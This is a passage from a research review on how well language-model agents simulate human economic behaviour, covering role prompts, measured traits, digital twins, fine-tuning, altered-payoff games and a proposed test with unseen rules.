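Models may also act as if others were more rational than they are, as Hutschemaekers suspected of GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that models tend to be "hyper-rational" where people make errors. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a finding that models are less loss-averse than people. A school admissions simulation that uses such a model could miss students who avoid ranking a popular school first because rejection would upset them.

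### Role descriptions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model whom to play. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. This changed prediction accuracy by between –0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It made little difference even in experiments on development, where age affects behaviour.

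This test may understate the value of a role description, because the transcript already records how the person has behaved. A designer simulating a new rule has no such record. Profiles helped in Qian and colleagues' leader elections, but they included answers about leadership and risk, which are directly relevant to the task.

Describing a group in the prompt can make a model's forecasts worse. The SimBench scores of five leading models fell by an average of 1.2 points when the prompt specified a gender and by 9.9 when it specified how religious the group was. Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which the groups differed most, so these losses are probably near the upper end of the range.

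Role descriptions can greatly change behaviour without making it more human. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave agents a self-interested role in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, which had always cooperated, stopped cooperating altogether. In another game, pairs of agents tried to agree on a name. Phi-3 groups settled on a shared name in 90 percent of runs when the prompt described each agent in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table.

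### Measured behavioural traits

A designer can replace the general description with measurements of how a real person behaves. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried this in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 coins, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

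The researchers used a survey of 1,000 people in the United States, who had made choices for real money. The survey measured 21 traits, including altruism, risk aversion, dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish. They gave each of 1,000 agents one respondent's traits, age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. They then showed the agents 1,000 offers from an earlier experiment and compared the agents' decisions with people's.

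Without traits, the agents accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people's acceptance rate rose gradually with the offer. Adding all 21 traits reduced the distance between GPT-4o's decisions and people's by 69 percent, from 0.289 to 0.090 on the researchers' scale. When GPT-4o made the offers, the traits reduced the distance by only 18 percent. A proposer has to guess what the other player will accept, which she can't learn from a list of her own traits.

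The best number of traits also depended on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, six traits cut the distance from human decisions to accept or reject by 64 percent, but all 21 cut it by only 24 percent. Kitadai and colleagues could see which version worked better because they had human results for the game. A designer testing a new rule would not have those results.

Some of the traits also nearly describe the game itself. An agent told that it dislikes having less than others and likes to punish unfairness has most of what it needs to reject a low offer. The traits are still useful if the same measurements predict behaviour in other games, but the researchers tested only this one. Different people supplied the traits and played the game, so the results cannot show whether each agent resembled the person it copied.

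### Copies of particular people

Some researchers try to simulate named individuals, using what each person has told them in surveys or interviews. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from the simulation company Semilattice, summarises two results that seem hard to reconcile. Toubia and colleagues' Twin-2K-500 project reported an accuracy of 0.717 for its simulated copies. A large follow-up study of the same people found that, on new material, the copies' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

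The two numbers measure different things, so they do not show a fall from 0.717 to 0.20 on one scale. The accuracy is

accuracy = 1 – average distance between the two answers ÷ width of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, a copy that answers 4 when the person answers 5 is off by a quarter of the scale's width and scores 0.75. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 on average and scores 0.70 without using any information about them. An accuracy of 0.717 can therefore look better than it is, although Dahiya reports that it amounts to 87.7 percent of the human ceiling.

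The correlation is a more direct test of whether a copy captures what distinguishes one person from another. A correlation of 0.20 means the copies' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. The copies' answers also varied too little and were too close to the population average. A designer who used them to decide which families need help with a school application would learn little about individual families and would underestimate how many are at either extreme.

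Giving agents richer information about people helps them predict survey answers. Dahiya describes a project by Park and colleagues that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents predicted survey answers about 85 percent as well as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But Bin Tareaf notes that these agents did worse in interactive economic games, which are closer to what a designer wants to simulate.

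### Correcting the results with a small human sample

A designer can also leave the agents as they are and subtract the error that a small human trial reveals, in the way Hullman and colleagues describe. How much this saves depends on how well the simulated answers track individual people. If each person in the trial has a simulated counterpart, and the designer can run as many further agents as she likes, a standard statistical result gives

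equivalent sample = people tested ÷ (1 – r²)

where r is the correlation between people's answers and their counterparts', and the designer gives the simulation the best possible weight. With a correlation of 0.20, testing 100 people is as informative as testing about 104 without a simulation. With a correlation of 0.70, it is as informative as testing about 196. So copies as weak as those in the follow-up study would save almost nothing, though the correction would still keep their average error from misleading her.

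The correction also changes only the estimate and leaves any bias in the agents as it was. The error can change with the rule, so a designer whose program searches thousands of rules would need more human trials than she could run.

### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected data, changes the agents themselves. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of the transcripts that Binz and colleagues used. On tasks that Centaur had not seen in training, its predictions of human responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the average loss from reasoning training, so further training can evidently make a model predict human responses better or worse.

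Binz also led the development of Centaur, so an outside test is useful. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.56, both higher than the base model. Centaur did better where people differed, because it kept the variety in the base model's answers, while the ordinary version did better where people agreed. Hu and colleagues think the best simulators will have to combine these strengths.

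Neither test closely resembles a designer's problem. The transcripts include a person's earlier choices from the same session, so Centaur can predict that someone who has taken risks will take another. No such choices exist for a rule that nobody has played under yet. Each SimBench question is posed on its own, and neither test had several Centaur agents respond to one another.

### Knowing what a rule does and acting it out

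A fitted agent may have the right beliefs and still react wrongly to a new rule. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this with an invented example in *Bias Cascade*. People in the example cooperate only if they believe it will benefit them. The share who believe this rises from a quarter under the old rule to three quarters under the new one, and cooperation rises with it. The simulated people hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, as a model might after training that rewards helpfulness, so the designer concludes that the new rule has no effect.

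In a second example, the forecast is even worse, although each simulated player chooses each number exactly as often as people do. Two players choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again, hoping to match. The first player always repeats her choice. Under the old rule, the second player cannot see that choice and repeats her own, so they match half the time. Under the new rule, she can see it. A human second player copies it and always matches, while a simulated one chooses the other number and never matches. Every player chooses 1 half the time under both rules, so comparing individual choices would not reveal the problem.

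Zheng and colleagues then looked for such failures in 30 tasks based on classic social science experiments. They asked each model to predict whether a change in conditions would raise or lower the outcome, then had agents run by the same model act out the experiment under both conditions. Each agent received a real person's personality scores, age range and education. A model's net score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The table shows four of the eight models.

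| | Net score, prediction | Net score, simulation | Simulations in the right direction | Simulations in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 66% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 59% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | 0.26 | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 | 53% | 27% |

All eight models predicted effects better than they acted them out. The models may have made some of these predictions from accounts of the original experiments in their training data, so the gap could be smaller for a rule that nobody has studied. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation, its net score rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, which could be due to chance. Rewording the general instructions changed the score more, with results ranging from 0.22 to 0.59.

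The simulations did worse when an effect passed through more steps, such as several rounds of agents reacting to one another. The average net score was 0.30 for the seven tasks in behavioural economics but 0.01 for the seven on networks and communication, where results in the wrong direction were about as common as results in the right one. These scores count only the direction of an effect, so a model can score well and still be badly wrong about the effect's size.

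For this kind of experiment, then, a designer would do better to ask the model to predict the outcome than to simulate it with agents. She gets a forecast for each rule she can describe, but not a population of agents with human biases.

### Familiar games with altered payoffs

Bin Tareaf changed the rules of well-known games to see whether agents would adjust. The benchmark, SILICA, contains five games, which Bin Tareaf ran with 12 open models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

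The agents had trouble matching human behavior even under the usual rules. In a shared-fund game, eight of 11 models matched people's opening contributions of about half their money, but none matched their last-round contributions, and only one showed the usual decline. A simple hand-written agent that contributes when others do reproduced the decline, with its contributions falling from 48 percent of its money to 7 percent. Contributions rise among people when players can pay to punish one another, but final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

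In the altered ultimatum game, the responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so someone who wanted only points would reject anything below 40. Bin Tareaf showed each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejection paid more. Its cutoff was close to the one usually reported for people in the ordinary game, where rejection pays nothing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, changed its decision at 40.

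Qwen3-32B also carried over a habit from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people often defect in the last round. In the altered version, cooperating always had a higher payoff than defecting, but it cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds.

These results suggest that a human-looking bias can be little more than a memorised number or habit that stays in place when the reason for it has gone. But people wouldn't necessarily use R1-Distill's cutoff of 40 either. Suppose each point by which a responder trails the proposer bothers her as much as losing 0.75 points. In the ordinary game she rejects offers below 30, because at 30 she trails by 40 points, which bothers her as much as losing the 30 she gains. If rejection gives her 40 and the proposer nothing, she should reject offers below 46. An offer of 46 leaves her 8 points behind, which bothers her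 as much as losing 6 points, so it is worth 40 to her.

Her bias is the same in both games but leads to different cutoffs. An agent that had learned her cutoff of 30 would match her in the ordinary game but be off by 16 points in the altered one. An agent without her bias would be off by only 6 in the altered game. Bin Tareaf compared models' choices in the altered games with the choices the payoffs favor, and took all the human data from published experiments. SILICA therefore shows whether a model adjusts to new payoffs, but not whether it adjusts as people do.

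### Reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to make the problem worse for some biases but not others. They tend to lose biases that come from miscalculation, as GPT-5-mini did when it bid almost perfectly in auctions. The transcripts are consistent with this, since reasoning training reduced models' resemblance to people slightly more than instruction training did. The loss was especially large in experiments on reasoning.

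Reasoning models may be less prone to excessive politeness. In the simulated conversations of Bian and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less relentlessly positive than the other models and changed the subject more readily. In SILICA, R1-Distill adjusted best to the altered ultimatum game, but it was the only reasoning-trained model tested, and its cooperation rate was still above the human range.

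Giving a model more time to reason made little difference on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, while that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0. But in individual games, the instruction to reason can greatly change behaviour. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 99 percentage points. A designer who adds that instruction, which she might regard as neutral, would get a simulated population that behaves differently.

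Most of the evidence on remedies comes from models older than those now in use. Kitadai and colleagues adjusted traits in models from 2024 and 2025, and Centaur is built on a model from 2024. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, but the only remedy they tried was giving the models personality profiles. They found that the problem persists in these models, but did not test whether measured economic traits or training on human choices would reduce it.

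### A test with unseen rules

The most direct way to find out whether a bias lasts is to fit agents to people's behaviour under some rules, have them forecast behaviour under others, and then check the forecasts by running those other rules with people. In a small version of this test using the ultimatum game, researchers would record people's decisions when rejection pays nothing and when it pays 20 points, fit the agents to those decisions, and use them to forecast what happens when rejection pays 40.

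The table shows the lowest offer that each of three invented kinds of responder would accept. The first is the one who minds getting less than the proposer.

| | Rejection pays 0 | Rejection pays 20 | Rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds getting less than the proposer | 30 | 38 | 46 |
| Cares only about her own points | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Always uses the familiar cutoff | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first and third responders behave identically when rejection pays nothing, so the researchers could not determine from that version alone which one their agents resembled. When rejection pays 40, offers of 35 and 43 distinguish all three responders. The first rejects both, the second rejects only 35, and the third accepts both.

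People in real groups differ, so the agents would have to forecast what share accepts each offer. With 200 people responding to each offer, the measured share would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true one. The researchers should publish the forecasts before the human trial and recruit new participants for it. They should also use unpublished rules, since the results for published ones may be in a language model's training data.

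The agents' predictions also need to be compared with simple forecasts. One could assume that nobody changes their behaviour, and another that everyone cares only about points. A third could extend the trend from the two recorded rules. In this example, it would correctly predict a cutoff of 46 for the first responder, whose earlier cutoffs were 30 and 38. If the agents' predictions are no more accurate than the trend forecast, the designer gains nothing by simulating.

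A harder test would change something other than the payoff for rejection. Suppose a lottery picks the offer, while the proposer still receives the rest. People who reject low offers because they mind getting less than the proposer should keep rejecting them, but people who do so to punish a greedy proposer should start accepting. The earlier records may not distinguish these motives, so agents that fit those records equally well could make opposite forecasts.

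The shared-pool study ran this kind of test on its imitation-trained networks, but the formula it tested was close to a rule in the training data. A designer repeating the test for her own mechanism should hold out for testing rules that differ from those in the training data about as much as the rules she hopes to introduce do.
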